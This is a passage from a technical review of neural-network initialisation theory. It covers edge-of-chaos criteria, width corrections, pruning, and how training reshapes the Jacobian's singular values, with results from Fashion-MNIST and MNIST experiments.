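Tests on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing, showed that the first layer also matters. Caesar compared the rules in 12 settings after tuning the learning rate of every rule and the weight variance or slope of the standard rules. Crinit beat the best tuned rule in eight settings and tied in four. When Caesar gave Crinit the usual first layer, it won only two, tied nine and lost one. Caesar explains that gradient descent changes small weights by a larger fraction at each step. Much of Crinit's advantage over well-tuned rules therefore comes from how fast the first layer learns, not from how well signals cross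 the other layers.

The tuning does support the theory in another way. For tanh networks with Gaussian weights and no biases, the best weight variances lay on either side of 1.31, the edge at this finite width, rather than around 1, the edge at infinite width.

In ReLU networks of width 64 with 96 layers, the width correction made little difference to accuracy, which was 48.0 per cent with it and 49.1 per cent without it. Larger weights lengthen the signals but can't stop a ReLU network from mapping different inputs to nearly the same direction. Lyapunov initialisation helped at width 10 because the signal there shrank more than a millionfold. At width 64, the signal typically keeps about 15 per cent of its length over 96 layers.

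When depth is three times the width, the theory predicts that no setting of a tanh network with Gaussian weights can both preserve differences and avoid too much compression. At width 32 and 96 layers, tanh networks indeed reached only 66.0 per cent accuracy with Crinit and 68.4 per cent without the width correction. The leaky ReLU version reached 89.4 per cent, not counting 22 networks that diverged.

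All these networks are small, and the datasets are easy by current standards. The 96-layer networks were less accurate than the 32-layer ones under every rule in the table, so extra depth did not help in such short training runs. Caesar notes that ReLU networks in practice rely on normalisation and skip connections, which these tests leave out. Both make the growth of small changes depend much less on the exact weight variance, so precise initialisation probably helps less in modern architectures.

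### Training after pruning

Random pruning shrinks gradients at every layer as much as it shrinks input changes, so a deep pruned network should hardly learn unless the remaining weights become larger to compensate.

*On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* tests this on Fashion-MNIST with networks of width 256 and various depths, pruned at random before training. Rescaling the remaining weights made the pruned networks considerably easier to train, but it was not enough at extreme sparsity, as the theory predicts. The experiment does not cover the common practice of pruning after training, when the weights are no longer independent.

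### How training changes the Jacobian

Even weak dependence between weights can invalidate the proofs. For ReLU networks, the same paper proves that the largest singular value stays the same if the correlations between Gaussian weights in a layer are much smaller than 1/(N^(3/2) ln N), where N is the layer's width. For a width of 256, this bound is about 0.00004. In the paper's experiments, networks started with correlated weights, made by adding the same random number to every weight in a layer. Networks of large depth could still train when the correlation was weak, but not when it was strong.

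Training creates more structured dependence because it strengthens the directions useful for the task. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simplified model, a linear network with on/off gates between its layers. The gates resemble the active and inactive neurons of a ReLU network, but they are drawn once and stay the same for every input and throughout training. The Jacobian is then a product of weight matrices and fixed gates, which is much easier to analyse.

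In this model, there is an exact law for how each singular value s_k changes during training with very small steps, provided that the weight matrices of neighbouring layers match in a certain way:

rate of change of s_k = −L s_k^(2−2/L) × G_k

Here L is the number of layers and G_k is the derivative of the loss with respect to s_k. With 10 layers the exponent is 1.8. If two directions would reduce the loss equally but one has twice the singular value of the other, the larger singular value grows about 3.5 times as fast, so the gap between them widens.

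Ordinary random weights do not meet the matching condition. Haas and colleagues derived an approximate version of the law without it. They assumed instead that the singular values grow or shrink exponentially with depth, and that successive parts of the network share nearly the same principal directions. They proved that very deep random networks have the first property, and that the second follows for the leading directions once the singular values are far enough apart. They did not prove that these properties persist during training, but assumed it and checked it by experiment.

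A network with 10 layers of 128 neurons and half of its gates open was trained to classify MNIST digits. After training, the logarithms of the singular values still followed roughly straight lines as layers were added, so each direction had a nearly constant growth rate. But the singular values had split into two groups, a large one and a small one, and the network's response was concentrated in relatively few directions. The principal directions of the later layers also matched those of the whole network more closely than before training.

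This network did not start on the edge of chaos, because with σ_w² = 1 and half of the gates closed, its initial growth factor is 1/2. The experiment therefore shows how training separates directions, but not whether a network that starts on the edge stays there. The gates were also fixed, whereas training a real ReLU network changes which neurons are active for which inputs.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary networks develop similar structure. Haas and colleagues cite Oymak and colleagues, who found in 2019 that trained fully connected and convolutional networks often have a few large singular values and many small ones. They also cite a 2018 study by Novak and colleagues, which related how sensitive networks are to small input changes to how well they perform on new data.

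### Do trained networks stay near the edge?

A deep network without skip connections cannot solve its task if it loses the differences that the task depends on. In the polynomial test, the orthogonal networks at the usual scale initially multiplied the length of the signal by about 0.59 per layer. After training, their output had to vary with the input on roughly the same scale as the polynomial. If the total growth over 60 layers lies between 1/10 and 10, the average factor per layer lies between 0.96 and 1.04. Training must therefore have brought these networks much closer to preserving the size of changes, at least for the input changes they had to distinguish.

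This argument does not extend to the other directions. A network that recognises digits should give the same answer for two differently written sevens, but different answers for a seven and a one, so it can shrink some differences and enlarge others. A random perturbation combines both kinds of difference. Its average growth factor could therefore be far from 1 in a network that works well, or close to 1 in a network that preserves size in hardly any direction.

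Training also changes a network's initial statistics. It lowered the correlation between photographs in the dropout network of *Dropout Universality* and made the initially Gaussian weights of Qu and colleagues' digit-recognition network heavy-tailed.

One can also look for critical behaviour in avalanches, which here are runs of consecutive layers in which a perturbation stays above its starting size. On the finite-width edge, where the random walk has no drift, the probability that an avalanche lasts exactly T layers should fall as T^(−3/2). If one sums the logarithm of the squared size over the run, the probability of a total S should fall as S^(−4/3). Caesar cites measured exponents of 1.53 and 1.34, close to these values, and names Ghavasieh and colleagues (2025) among those who found this pattern. But an untrained network on the edge has the same exponents, so finding them in a trained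 network would not show that training had produced them. A direct test would measure the average growth per layer in the same network before and after training.

Such a test would also have to measure individual layers. Growth in early layers and shrinkage in later ones, as in the language model studied in *Chaos in reason*, can partly cancel, so a network's overall growth can be moderate even when many of its layers are far from the edge.
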